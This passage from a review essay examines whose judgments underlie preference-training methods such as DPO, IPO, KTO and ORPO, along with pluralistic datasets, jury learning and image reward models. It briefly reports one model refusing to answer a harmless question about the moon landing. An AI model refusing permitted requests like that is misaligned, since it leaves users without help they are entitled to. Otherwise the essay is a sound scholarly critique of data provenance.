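GPT-4, rather than human raters, scored the responses to a large set of prompts in UltraFeedback, a public dataset from 2023. Later researchers converted the scores into chosen and rejected pairs. Hong and colleagues trained their best models on UltraFeedback alone. In their introduction, they describe preference training as a way to align models with "human values", and they don't mention in the main text that GPT-4 produced the ratings. GPT-4 also judged the finished models on AlpacaEval, a test that compares a model's answers with those of a reference model, so a high score there shows that GPT-4 rates the answers of a model trained on its own judgments highly.

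GPT-4's scores still depend on human judgment, but less directly. OpenAI used RLHF to train GPT-4, as Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention, so the scores depend partly on the people OpenAI paid to rate earlier outputs, and also on whoever wrote the scoring instructions for UltraFeedback. A model has no nationality or age to report, so a reader would instead need to know who wrote the instructions, which model applied them and whose ratings had shaped that model.

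*Constitutional AI* centers its method on instructions. Anthropic's researchers wrote principles, and a model used them to judge which of two responses was less harmful. Coyne points out that such principles are specific enough to contain some of the developers' own preferences, while simply telling raters to avoid harm conveys almost none. The model interprets the principles using what it learned from its training text. Coyne thinks its verdicts may reflect independent moral reasoning, community standards or a mixture of both.

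Written principles have one clear advantage over a pool of anonymous raters, because outsiders can read the principles and object to them. Outsiders cannot inspect the model's interpretation in the same way. Two models given the same principle could disagree about a response, much as two raters could.

Some researchers have moved further from human judgment. SimPO, a 2024 method, also uses UltraFeedback, and in some of its experiments a reward model picks the best and worst of several responses written by the starting model. *IPO* (2025), not to be confused with identity preference optimization, takes its preferences from the probabilities that small language models assign to text. It is meant to avoid paying human annotators or prompting large models such as GPT-4. Models trained this way performed nearly as well as models trained on a conventional reward model's preferences, and sometimes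 better. The method is still called preference optimization, although no person or model states a preference.

Model and human ratings can also both be wrong. In one example from Anthropic's data, a user asks for the sum of 7 and 2, and the chosen response is "11". The DPO model gave the right answer in a long, rambling reply, but GPT-4 preferred "11" and called it accurate. Rafailov and colleagues print this example and point out GPT-4's mistake. The original rater may have had only a worse alternative to choose from, but a reader can't tell that from the triple.

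### The case for leaving the raters to others

Researchers who develop algorithms have good reason to say little about raters. They mainly claim that the algorithm finds the model that best fits a set of preferences, and the mathematics doesn't depend on whose preferences they are. In 2018, Leike and colleagues explicitly described their approach, training with learned reward models, as "agnostic to the ethical paradigm", to the user's preferences and to the legal or social framework, provided that people supply enough feedback.

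In an experiment with film reviews, Rafailov and colleagues replaced the human raters with a sentiment classifier, so that they knew the exact reward the model was supposed to maximize. Even without human preferences, DPO achieved the highest reward for any given amount of drift from the starting model, over 22 training runs with various methods and settings. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues prove that IPO's loss has exactly one best solution for any set of pairwise preferences, including circular ones, as long as the comparisons cover every response the model can give.

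Shared datasets also make experiments easier to interpret. If each research group recruited its own raters, nobody could tell whether a better score came from the algorithm or the raters. For this reason, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained the methods they compared on the same data under matching settings. Some of their tests have correct answers that don't depend on anyone's taste. On a set of school mathematics problems, a model trained with DPO on UltraFeedback scored 40.0%, while the same model trained with KTO scored 53.5%. A reader can accept that improvement without knowing where the ratings came from.

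Finally, a method researcher can only repeat what a dataset's creators wrote about the raters, and a citation does that in less space. Lambert and colleagues, who quote the passage from Leike, hold a compatible view: the organization that builds an application with RLHF must answer questions about whose preferences it includes and how it weighs them. That responsibility does not fall on a researcher who publishes only an equation, because they have not built an application.

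This argument defends the algorithms better than it defends the papers, because method researchers usually publish more than an equation. Hong and colleagues and Ethayarajh and colleagues also released code and trained models. Other people can download and use these models, and each model's behavior reflects particular ratings. By Lambert and colleagues' standard, whoever builds a product on such a model has to answer for the model's preferences, and will need the researchers' help to do so.

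### Following the citations

Leaving the description of raters to dataset creators works only if readers can find that description. Three of the four method papers used Anthropic's dialogues, but they cite different sources for them. Rafailov and colleagues cite the paper by Bai and colleagues that contains the worker survey and the instructions. Hong and colleagues cite that paper in one place and *Constitutional AI* in another, for the same dataset. Ethayarajh and colleagues cite an Anthropic paper about red teaming (deliberately trying to provoke harmful output). They also cite the paper with the survey, but for the RLHF method.

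For UltraFeedback, Hong and colleagues cite the researchers who converted GPT-4's scores into pairs, so a reader has to check the cited paper to find out who created the scores. Hong and colleagues also used a version of the dataset that a third group had cleaned.

These slips are small and common, and they do not affect the algorithms. They matter to anyone trying to judge whether a trained model reflects "human preferences", because they can lead a reader to a paper about other data or one that barely mentions the raters. Fixing them takes little work. Ethayarajh and colleagues needed only a paragraph to warn that their datasets were unrepresentative, and they did not have to recruit new training raters.

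### What a gain on a default dataset measures

Ethayarajh and colleagues call Anthropic's dialogues, SHP and OpenAssistant the "canonical feedback datasets in academic research". Shen and colleagues likewise observed in 2024 that a few public datasets serve as defaults. When most researchers test their methods on the same few datasets, they learn which methods best fit those ratings, but not how much people other than the raters would like the results.

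Hong and colleagues fitted a reward model to each dataset, then used it to compare responses from models trained on the same dataset. For the largest model in this experiment, it scored ORPO's responses above DPO's 70.9% of the time on Anthropic's data and 57.8% of the time on UltraFeedback. ORPO apparently matched the preferences in both datasets better than DPO did. But if Anthropic's workers had unusual tastes, the reward model would reproduce them, and the experiment could not reveal it.

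Using a different judge can change the conclusion. Ethayarajh and colleagues compared KTO and DPO by measuring how often each model's responses beat a reference answer from the OpenAssistant dataset.

| Judge | KTO's win rate | DPO's win rate | Significant difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 65.2% | 60.0% | No |
| Workers at an annotation service | 72.9% | 62.1% | Yes |

The workers and GPT-4 agreed on 68.7% of the KTO comparisons and 65.9% of the DPO ones. Both judges put KTO ahead, but the strength of the evidence depended on the judge. The workers made only 214 comparisons for each method, after the researchers had removed questions that required specialist knowledge. The paper doesn't say who the workers were, so readers can't tell whether another group would have favored KTO as strongly.

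Comparisons between papers that use the same dataset are less reliable than the argument for shared data suggests. Hong and colleagues trained a model with ORPO on UltraFeedback, and it scored 11.33% on the newer version of AlpacaEval. Zephyr β, which other researchers had trained with DPO on the same dataset, scored 10.99%. Ethayarajh and colleagues ran both methods on UltraFeedback and got 5.0% for ORPO and 7.8% for DPO. They started from a model that had already learned to imitate good responses, whereas Hong and colleagues designed ORPO to work without that stage.

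When Hong and colleagues switched to the cleaned version of the UltraFeedback ratings, their score rose from 11.33% to 12.20%. This gain was larger than ORPO's lead over Zephyr β, but both differences are within the margin of error of about one point for each score.

### Disagreement among raters reaches the algorithm

The claim that an algorithm works for any preferences is hardest to maintain when raters disagree, because the training method has to handle their disagreement somehow. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues define the preference they want to learn as an average "over humans h", meaning the chance that a randomly chosen person prefers one response to the other. They never say which humans, although the average depends on who is included.

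The earlier example of two images shows what the algorithm contributes. If the starting model produces images A and B equally often, and the comparison responses are split equally too, the general solution in the IPO paper reduces to

A's share of outputs = σ( (p − ½) / τ ).

Here p is the fraction of raters who prefer A, and τ, like β, sets the penalty for drifting. With τ at 0.1, the model produces A 93% of the time when A won 76% of the pool's comparisons, compared with over 99.99% under the standard reward. When A won 41%, the model produces A 29% of the time, compared with 2.6% under the standard reward. The two penalties are not on quite the same scale, because a probability cannot exceed 1 and a Bradley–Terry reward can grow without limit. Even so, IPO produces the less popular image more often than the standard reward does, though the raters' majority preference still determines which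 image is more common.

The difference grows when each comparison has only one rater. A single vote for A looks like unanimous support, even if a fifth of the population would choose B. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO's ideal solution then never produces B, however high the drift penalty. IPO's ideal solution produces B in 38% of outputs when τ is 1 and in 0.7% when τ is 0.1. Developers can stop training early to avoid such extremes.

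In the KTO paper, Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that DPO can favor the response that a minority of raters prefers if the starting model was already strongly inclined toward it. For example, if 55% of raters prefer A to B and β is 0.1, DPO still favors B if the starting model was more than about seven times as likely to produce B as A. With its default settings, KTO always favors the majority's choice, which the researchers present as protection against a bad outcome.

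KTO also largely ignores examples that the model finds very hard to fit, on the theory that some are labeling mistakes. A response that a minority sincerely likes could look like a mistake too, and Ethayarajh and colleagues concede that KTO may discard necessary data. To convert preference pairs, they label every chosen response "desirable" and every rejected one "undesirable", an assumption they call naive. This also changes what the data means, since a rater who picked the less harmful of two harmful responses didn't say that it was good.

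Coyne writes that the DPO, IPO and KTO papers are consistent with any of the three roles for raters because they take preference data for granted. This is true of where the data come from, but less true of how the algorithms use them. KTO favors the majority, which suits raters who extend the designers' judgment or report facts. But when the ratings are evidence about a divided community, Coyne advises keeping the percentage on each side, and favoring the majority works against that.

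This objection therefore applies to the algorithm as well as to claims about its results. Ethayarajh and colleagues reach a similar conclusion on practical grounds. Their analysis suggests that DPO should do better when ratings contain little noise or contradiction, and KTO when they contain a lot. They think KTO performed well partly because public datasets combine the judgments of many people who contradict one another. If they are right, a researcher has to know something about the raters to choose the better method.

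### Assumptions about what a preference is

Lambert and colleagues trace RLHF's ideas through philosophy, economics and control theory, and list premises the field adopted, including that human preferences exist, that all of them can be measured, and that a higher reward means better behavior. Engineers developed much of the mathematics for problems with a clear definition of success, such as controlling a machine with as little energy as possible. Preferences are less orderly because they change over time, and people have preferences about their own preferences and other people's. Some economists doubt that preferences are more than a convenient way to describe habits, duties and social norms.

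Lambert and colleagues are right that method papers mostly inherit these premises. Rafailov and colleagues assume that a hidden reward function generates people's choices, and Ethayarajh and colleagues refer to the "true" reward behind them. But researchers also examine some of the premises. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues wrote their paper to challenge the idea that a single reward per response can replace pairwise choices. Ethayarajh and colleagues admit that a theory of how people feel about monetary gambles almost certainly doesn't describe how they judge text, and ask how such feelings vary from person to person.

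An algorithm's ability to maximize a reward doesn't depend on whether a higher reward means better behavior. DPO's success with the sentiment classifier would stand even if nobody liked positive film reviews. Researchers need to assume that a higher reward means better behavior only when they call the resulting model "aligned with human preferences", because they then rely on the ratings to represent what people want.

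Rafailov and colleagues open their paper with an example that makes even this phrase look doubtful. They write that a language model should know about a misconception that half of all people believe, but shouldn't assert it in half of its answers. They evidently don't want a model that mirrors what people in general think. In DPO, however, the model can learn which belief is mistaken only from the labels, and if half the raters share the misconception, their labels may split evenly. The researchers need raters who know better, but the loss function doesn't include that requirement.

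## Papers that recruit raters to represent a population

Some researchers want raters to represent the people a model will affect. Different raters would have preferred a different model, so these researchers consider the choice of raters part of the training method and think a paper should report it as carefully as the loss function. They have proposed algorithms, collected datasets and, in one case, asked members of the public to write a model's principles.

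### Choosing whose labels count

*Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) starts from the problem that classifiers for toxic comments usually learn the majority's label, although people often disagree about what is toxic. No classifier can satisfy everyone, so somebody's view has to prevail, and the usual procedure picks the majority's without anyone deciding that it should. Gordon and colleagues want the person who deploys the classifier to choose openly whose view it follows.

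That person specifies a jury, usually of twelve, by describing each juror, for example as a Black woman or a conservative man. When a new comment arrives, a model predicts how each rater in the dataset would score it from 0 to 4, without the raters seeing it. The program draws 100 juries that fit the description, averages the predicted scores within each one, and takes the median of those averages as the verdict.

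Five people rated each of the dataset's 107,620 comments. The 17,280 raters reported their gender, race, age, education and politics, whether they were parents, and whether religion was important to them. Predictions of an individual's score were off by 0.61 points on average, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes the same prediction for everybody. A version given raters' groups but not their individual histories was off by 0.81. Most of the improvement therefore came from the individual histories, and demographic labels alone were a fairly weak guide to a person's judgment.

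Gordon and colleagues then asked 18 moderators of online communities to design juries for an imaginary platform, and could analyze 16 of the results. The original raters were 74% white. Compared with those raters, the moderators' juries had a share of non-white members 2.9 times as large and a share of non-binary members 31.5 times as large. These juries reversed about 14% of the standard classifier's decisions about whether a comment was toxic, mostly on comments that the original raters had disagreed about more than usual.

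Coyne assigns jury learning to the role of authority, but these juries were deliberately neither random nor representative, so they don't meet Coyne's own condition for that role. Seven of the moderators said they gave groups more or less voice depending on the groups' relevant experience or knowledge. That is a reason to treat jurors as witnesses, which is closer to evidence than to authority.

The system can also find the smallest change to a jury that would reverse its verdict. Gordon and colleagues offer this as a way to see how much a decision depends on the jury, but someone could also use it to pick a jury that gives the verdict they want. They acknowledge that a user could exclude a relevant group, and that a jury of racists would produce a racist classifier. They reply that they offer a fair procedure but don't guarantee fair outcomes. They recommend that organizations publish the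 makeup of their juries, let affected people challenge it, and provide a public version of the tool for trying out alternatives.

### Protecting the group that fares worst

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, address the same problem inside the training algorithm. Ordinary DPO minimizes the average loss over all comparisons, so a large group can outweigh a small one. Their method instead looks for the model π that minimizes

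max over groups g of L(π; D_g),

where D_g contains group g's comparisons and L is the average DPO loss on them. During training, the algorithm gives more weight to groups whose comparisons the model has fitted badly so far. It also corrects for group size, so that a group with little data isn't at a disadvantage.

In the earlier example of two images, group 1 prefers A 90% of the time and group 2 prefers it 20% of the time. If a single reward has to serve both groups and implies that A wins with probability q, the losses are

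group 1: −0.9 ln q − 0.1 ln(1 − q)
group 2: −0.2 ln q − 0.8 ln(1 − q).

The larger of the two groups' losses is smallest at q = 0.5, where both equal 0.69. Raising q increases group 2's loss, and lowering it increases group 1's. Training therefore leaves the relative likelihood of the two images unchanged. This is true whether group 1 makes up 80% of the pool or 30%, so a recruiter can no longer reverse the reward by changing the proportions.

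This is also true if group 2 makes up only 1% of the pool, which may seem unfair to the other 99%. Ramesh and colleagues concede that the objective can be too conservative and lower average performance, and they offer a setting that balances performance for the worst-off group against the average. The developer also has to decide which groups to count, and a minority that hasn't been defined as a group gets no protection.

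Ramesh and colleagues' own method adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can answer each group differently. A sufficiently flexible model could then learn that A suits group 1 and B suits group 2, without having to compromise. A chatbot that worked this way would have to know or guess each user's group.

A test of group-robust IPO used survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, and Gemma-2B, a small Google language model. Compared with ordinary IPO, the group-robust version did better for the worst-served country and left smaller gaps between countries. However, the training data treated each country's most popular answer as the winner and a random alternative as the loser. If 51% of a country's respondents chose one answer, the answers of the other 49% could appear only as losers, so the method had no way to protect minorities within a country.

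### Datasets that identify their raters

Both methods need data that connect ratings to raters or their groups. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) collected such data from people born in 75 countries in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*. Researchers at Meta built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, which Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*.

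| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Raters | 1,500 English speakers | 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India |
| Recruitment | Prolific, a website for paid research participants | A data-labeling platform |
| Pay | £9 an hour | $28 to $90 an hour, depending on education and country |
| Sample design | US and UK samples matched to census data on age, gender and ethnicity; 33 other country studies, with quotas to even out world regions | Subsets balanced on age, gender and ethnicity in all five countries, 2,215 raters in total |
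| Task | Score up to four models' responses on a slider | Choose the preferred response out of four |
| Size | 8,011 conversations | 233,319 comparisons, 66% of them not in English |
| Median conversations per rater | 6 | 26 |
| Raters per prompt | One | At least 10 for 2,582 of the prompts |
| Written feedback | On each conversation | On 44% of comparisons |

Kirk and colleagues recorded each participant's age, gender, ethnicity, religion, education, employment, marital status, English proficiency, and countries of birth and residence. Participants also described their values and wrote instructions for an ideal AI model. They then held about six conversations: two on any subject, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community. The researchers wanted participants' own views, so they gave no guidelines on what counts as a good response. They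 object to data from a "generic human" because it presents particular people's tastes as universal.

Their results support the view that the choice of raters matters. Among the 21 language models that participants rated, one ranked seven places lower with participants from Asia than overall, and another ranked seven places higher with participants from Africa. The researchers also simulated letting small groups of Americans choose one model for everybody. Larger representative groups usually chose better. When only men chose, people who weren't men tended to be worse off. A group of a hundred white people chose better for the population as a whole than a representative group of the same size, but worse for people who weren't white, which a developer looking only at the population average would have missed.

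Participants in the US sample rated even the most popular model highest only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three random others. Kirk and colleagues conclude that no single model is likely to satisfy everyone. The 45% figure shows that people's first choices differ, but it doesn't measure how much they would mind getting their second choice.

Zhang and colleagues examine the range of responses that raters can choose from. With the polling company YouGov, they surveyed 15,000 people in nationally representative samples from the same five countries. Participants chose among responses written to express contrasting values, such as religious tradition versus secular reasoning, or personal autonomy versus economic and physical security. Preferences varied widely within every country. When 21 language models answered the same questions in English, almost all their answers leaned toward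 secular reasoning and autonomy. The models' answers matched only 41% of human preferences.

Raters can only choose among the responses they are shown. When Zhang and colleagues drew four responses from a model in the usual way, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time. Asking a model to write four responses with "diverse values" raised this to 60%, and they used this method to produce most of the opening responses in Community Alignment.

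They also tested whether the usual responses limit what a model can learn. They had GPT-4o judge PRISM's responses as if it favored a particular set of values, then trained models on its choices. These models barely moved toward those values. Models trained on more varied responses to the same prompts usually beat the original model on the chosen values, winning roughly 70% to 90% of comparisons after fine-tuning. The results show that even a carefully recruited pool of raters can't reveal certain disagreements if all the candidate responses are alike. They don't show what PRISM's participants wanted, because the experiment didn't use the participants' own choices.

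### What a choice between responses misses

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026), in *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, sorted all 1,500 written instructions in PRISM by the values they mentioned. Truthfulness was the most common, at 49%, and no other value reached 25%.

Respondents meant different things by truthfulness. Most just asked for facts or accuracy, but others wanted the AI to present every side, rely on expert consensus, or cite reliable sources. Some wanted it to share knowledge even if it was unpopular or politically incorrect, which can conflict with relying on expert consensus when most experts reject an unpopular claim. A rater who wants expert consensus and one who wants clear sources might choose the same response, and their pairwise labels would be identical.

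Respondents openly disagreed about other values. About 15% mentioned whether AI should seem human. Of these, 57% wanted it to, 33% didn't, and the rest were undecided or unclear. About 11% mentioned restrictions on what AI may say, and of these, 65% were in favor and 23% against.

Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale go too far when they also argue that binary comparisons can't capture conditions such as "unless expressly requested". A reward model scores a response together with its prompt, so if raters reject swearing in ordinary conversations but prefer it when a user asks for it, the model can learn the difference. The argument is more convincing about reasons and disagreement between people, since neither appears in a pairwise label.

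These percentages need some caution. The average answer was only 40 words long, and people may not have mentioned qualities they took for granted. The two human coders also reached only moderate agreement, scoring 0.49 where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. People don't always choose what they say they want, either. In 50 PRISM conversations the researchers checked, two participants preferred the response with the most factual errors. Asking people what they want can therefore correct some misreadings of their choices, though their choices show how they apply those wishes in practice.

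### Letting the public choose the principles

In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), from Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project, adapted Anthropic's method of training a model on written principles by asking the public for the principles. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and geography, and asked them to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals.

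Participants cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicate, nonsensical, offensive and irrelevant proposals, 275 statements remained. A program sorted participants into two opinion groups according to how they voted. The researchers then scored each statement by its group-aware consensus, which multiplies the share of each group that agrees:

consensus = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B).

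If 90% of each group agrees with a principle, the score is 0.81. If 95% of one group and 70% of the other agree, it is about 0.67. The researchers chose a cutoff of 0.723 because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. Either group, however small, could therefore block a principle if fewer than 72.3% of its members agreed with it.

*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes this process as a kind of majority rule, in which the principles most participants choose would govern everyone. The scoring rule is stricter than a simple majority, since both groups have to agree. But it protects only the two groups the program found, so a smaller minority spread across both has no veto. If the groups are divided on a subject, the rule leaves out both sides' principles, and the model has to rely on other principles and whatever it learned earlier.

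Huang and colleagues trained one model on the public's principles and another on Anthropic's, keeping everything else the same. The two sets of principles shared about half their ideas, but the public's put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities. The models did about equally well on tests of knowledge and mathematics. The public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of one test, and raters found no significant difference in helpfulness. In one example, the public's model explained why the moon landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

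On survey questions about political opinions, the public's model matched Americans slightly less well than the other model, scoring two to three percentage points lower for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public's model more often declined to give an opinion, in line with the public's wish for impartiality. A model can therefore follow people's wishes about how AI should behave without reproducing their opinions, and developers who want to represent a population have to decide which of the two they mean.

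The public had less control than the method's name suggests. Both models learned helpfulness from the same human ratings, which the public's principles did not affect. Huang and colleagues also reworded the winning statements as instructions and left the model to settle conflicts between them. They list many of these decisions and have published the anonymized votes and their code, so others can test a different cutoff.

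### How far a pool can speak for a population

Prolific's workers chose to join the site, so even a demographically balanced group of them is not a random sample, and they may differ from other people of the same age, gender and ethnicity. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that their participants lean white, Western and educated, and that paid workers' incentives may not match those of the wider population. Zhang and colleagues call their subsets of raters "balanced" and reserve "representative" for the YouGov survey, which also matched participants on education and region. Huang and colleagues excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because pilot tests without this filter had produced poor data. They thought this wouldn't bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but a large minority had not.

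The jury-learning results are another reason for caution, because a pool of raters can match the census and still have unusual opinions if demographic groups predict people's judgments only weakly. The PRISM simulations suggest that balanced recruitment is still better than hiring whoever is available, but a balanced pool supports a weaker claim than "the public prefers".

Even with a diverse pool of raters, ordinary training on PRISM or Community Alignment would combine everyone's choices into one compromise reward. Kirk and colleagues reply that their data let developers study disagreements before deciding how to combine the raters' choices, or adapt a model to each user. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale likewise suggest that companies consider personalized models. Personalization works well for tone, but it can't settle what a model should do when one user's wishes would harm somebody else.

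Finally, a developer may not be entitled to hand the decision to raters, since doing so blurs the clear responsibility that Coyne credits to extension. Gordon and colleagues recognize that a platform could use a jury to avoid taking a position and escape blame, but they insist that the organization remains accountable for its classifier. Kirk and colleagues add that some preferences may not deserve to count, for instance if people want humanlike chatbots without knowing the risks.

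These replies limit what a developer can delegate. A company can promise to follow a representative group's decision on whether its chatbot discusses elections, because the company would otherwise make that choice itself. But it can't use the group's vote to excuse a false accusation against a private person, who never agreed to be bound by that vote. The company also remains responsible for choosing the group, the question and the voting rule. Kirk and colleagues argue that participation "remains thin" because the people whose feedback makes RLHF work don't usually share in the profits.

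## How image-generation papers describe the people behind their scores

Researchers who train image generators on human judgments usually take those judgments from an image preference model, a reward model fitted to people's choices among generated images. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) lists PickScore, ImageReward and the HPS series among the models that researchers now routinely use to train generators, filter datasets and evaluate results. The teams behind these scores disagreed about who should judge the images: some wanted the person who had typed the prompt, while others hired annotators and taught them a common standard.

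### People judging their own images

For *Human Preference Score*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2023) downloaded the chat history of a public channel on Discord, a messaging platform, rather than recruiting people. In the channel, users of the image generator Stable Diffusion typed prompts to a bot, which returned several images, usually four. A user could send one back to get refined versions. The researchers counted each such request as a choice of that image over the others. They gathered 25,205 choices by 2,659 users, none of whom made more than 267.

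These users weren't rating images, so they had no rating instructions. A user might have sent back the best image or the one with the most room for improvement, and the chat log would look the same either way. Wu and colleagues warn that their data reflect the taste of "a small portion of people in the world", possibly biased toward those active on that Discord server. They add that many prompts came from experienced users who had tuned their wording to the software.

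Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application to collect people's preferences between generated images. A user wrote a prompt, saw two images, and picked one or declared a tie. The application then replaced the rejected image with a new one. Mannering and colleagues quote the instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer." Kirstain and colleagues advertised on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and asked users to sign in with a Gmail or Discord account. When they wrote the paper, they had collected 968,965 comparisons from 6,394 users, an average of about 150 each. They trained their scorer, PickScore, on 583,747 comparisons from 4,375 of those users. They report no ages, genders or countries, and mention only briefly that users' preferences may include biases and that some users may have judged carelessly.

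Kirstain and colleagues argue for using volunteers because paid workers have no stake in the image and don't know what the prompt's author had in mind. Anthropic's raters had the same advantage as the volunteers when they judged answers to their own requests. To measure this advantage, Kirstain and colleagues asked outsiders to predict users' choices. The outsiders matched the user 68.0% of the time, compared with 56.8% for random guessing, with half a point given for some ties. The researchers call these outsiders "expert human annotators" but explain in a footnote that they were friends and colleagues. PickScore reached 70.5%. The researchers call this superhuman but make clear that the people it beat were guessing what somebody else wanted.

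The Discord data gave a similar result. Human participants identified the user's chosen image 42.0% of the time, compared with 26.1% for guessing. Other people can evidently infer only part of why a prompt's author chose an image, although neither test can distinguish choices based on hidden intentions from careless clicks.

### Annotators with a rulebook

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, dismiss data of this kind as "noisy online user clicking" that follows no consistent standard. They hired annotators through a professional annotation company. Applicants studied a long instruction document and took a test, and the researchers rejected those who agreed too rarely with them and with the other annotators. Quality inspectors then checked every annotation. Xu and colleagues report that 95.8% of the annotators had at least a college-level education, but not how many annotators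 there were.

Xu and colleagues concede that "a thousand readers have a thousand Hamlets", but argue that raters can reach a consensus using objective criteria and social ethics. This is what Coyne calls extension. Agreement was modest on a sample of 778 pairs, where annotators agreed with researchers 65.3% of the time and researchers agreed with one another 71.2% of the time. For the test set, Xu and colleagues chose prompts from annotators who agreed with the researchers more often, so the scorer's reported accuracy of 65.1% measures how well it predicts those particular annotators' preferences.

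Some of the rules are cultural. The instructions treat an image of someone eating noodles with their hands as unfaithful to reality. They allow nudity in artworks but not in images of real people. The nudity rule follows a question that mentions "the Chinese cultural environment". In their discussion of broader impact, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that one reward model can't represent the variety of human aesthetics. They suggest training several and limiting the use of any single one.

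Wu, Hao and colleagues, who built the Discord dataset, also switched to paid raters for *Human Preference Score v2* (2023). They argue that relying on anonymous internet users makes it hard to control quality or analyze bias. They found, for example, that prompts repeated more than 50 times accounted for 34.9% of Pick-a-Pic's comparisons. Fifty contractors labeled images for the new dataset, HPD v2, and seven others checked the work. Applicants ranked 300 groups of images as a test. There was no fixed pass mark, and applicants whose rankings differed from the checkers' could still get the job by explaining their choices. The team hired 61% of applicants.

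The paper's table of the contractors' backgrounds lists 32 women and 25 men. Most were between 25 and 35, and 50 of the 57 had been to college or university. The table omits nationality, but the labelers' pay of 20 yuan an hour and a warning about errors in machine-translated prompts suggest that the contractors worked in Chinese. Wu and colleagues describe them as "average annotators rather than experts", but the paper's comparison table lists them as "Expert". The researchers acknowledge that the dataset may carry the biases of these 57 people.

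For *HPSv3*, Ma, Shui and colleagues (2025) used a crowdsourcing company, Fuxi Youling, and had 9 to 19 people judge each pair of images. About 56% of the annotators were women and 89% were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. To qualify, annotators had to agree with a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. This test imposed a fixed standard, although Ma and colleagues write that they impose none because preference is subjective.

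Ma and colleagues also trained the scorer only on newly annotated pairs whose combined verdict had at least 95% confidence. This removes many mistakes, but also many of the pairs on which people with different tastes would disagree. They say that their annotators capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers", a much narrower group than the "human" in the score's name suggests. The main text has no limitations section.

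| Dataset and scorer | Raters | Source of raters | Published background | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD v1, HPS | 2,659 users | Discord chat logs | None | 25,205 choices |
| Pick-a-Pic, PickScore | 6,394 users | Social media | None | 968,965 comparisons |
| ImageReward | Number not given | Annotation company | Education | 136,892 pairs |
| HPD v2, HPS v2 | 57 contractors | Hired after a ranking test | Gender, age, education, employment | 798,090 choices |
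| HPD v3, HPSv3 | Number not given | Crowdsourcing company | Gender, age, examples of occupations | 1.17 million comparisons |

### Different questions under one name

The raters also answered different questions. Pick-a-Pic asked only for a personal preference. The HPD v2 guide told contractors to rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal", while weighing how well each image matched the prompt and how well made it was. HPD v3 listed detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities, then told annotators to "choose the one you prefer" and not to judge by the match with the text alone. ImageReward asked for the image that best combined a match with the prompt, fidelity (a realistic, well-formed picture) and harmlessness.

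An example from the HPD v2 guide shows how much such rules decide in advance. The prompt is "A cat with two horns on its head." One image has elf ears instead of horns, and the other is blurry, with severe structural faults. The guide ranks the cat with elf ears first because a badly distorted image should lose even if it fits the prompt better. Fit with the prompt decides the ranking only when the images are about equally attractive. ImageReward's rules would probably give the same result, since they usually rank fidelity above fit with the prompt. A Pick-a-Pic user who wanted horns was free to choose either image.

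The datasets also differ on harmlessness. ImageReward's annotators are supposed to rank a less toxic image above a more toxic one, even if the more toxic one follows the prompt more closely. A Pick-a-Pic user who asked for a frightening monster might well have chosen the most frightening image, though the application banned sexual and other unsuitable content.

Mannering and colleagues conclude that ImageReward's instructions focus least on personal preference or aesthetics, and their own small experiment suggests that such wording affects which faces people rank highly. They are right about the emphasis, but ImageReward's annotators should still use personal taste in borderline cases, by asking which image they would prefer to receive from an "AI painter". ImageReward's document closely resembles the one OpenAI wrote for InstructGPT, which also relies on personal taste in such cases.

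It's unclear whether the annotators for HPD v3 answered only the question in the published instruction. Ma and colleagues print two examples of annotators' responses, and both record whether people correctly identified an image as synthetic, rather than which image they preferred. The paper doesn't explain the discrepancy.

Ma and colleagues also ran an experiment that shows how far the datasets can replace one another. They trained the same type of model separately on each of three older datasets and measured how often each version predicted the human choices in each test set.

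| Training data | ImageReward test | Pick-a-Pic test | HPD v2 test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageReward | 65.5% | 64.4% | 80.5% |
| Pick-a-Pic | 61.0% | 70.6% | 80.2% |
| HPD v2 | 62.6% | 64.4% | 82.3% |
| HPSv3's full mixture | 66.8% | 72.8% | 85.4% |

Among the first three versions, each did best on the test from its own dataset, beating the next best version by two to six percentage points. Differences between the raters are only one possible reason, because the datasets also differ in their prompts, images and questions. But HPSv3, in the last row, learned from a mixture of all three datasets plus HPD v3 and choices by users of the commercial generator Midjourney, and it predicted every test set better than the specialized version. If the pools of raters had wanted largely opposite things, combining the datasets should have made these predictions worse.

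Raters agree most often when one image is clearly worse. Two HPD v2 annotators agreed 93.1% of the time when comparing Stable Diffusion 2.0 with the weak model GLIDE, but only 65.2% of the time when comparing two versions of Stable Diffusion. High accuracy on a test with many easy pairs is therefore weak evidence of accuracy on close pairs, which become more common as generators improve.

### When the score becomes a target

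Researchers who optimize image generators against these scores add another step between the raters and the finished model. In 2023, Black and colleagues introduced DDPO, which trains diffusion models with reinforcement learning. One of their rewards was "aesthetic quality", as measured by the LAION aesthetics predictor. They describe the predictor as trained on 176,000 human ratings of images, without giving the source of the ratings.

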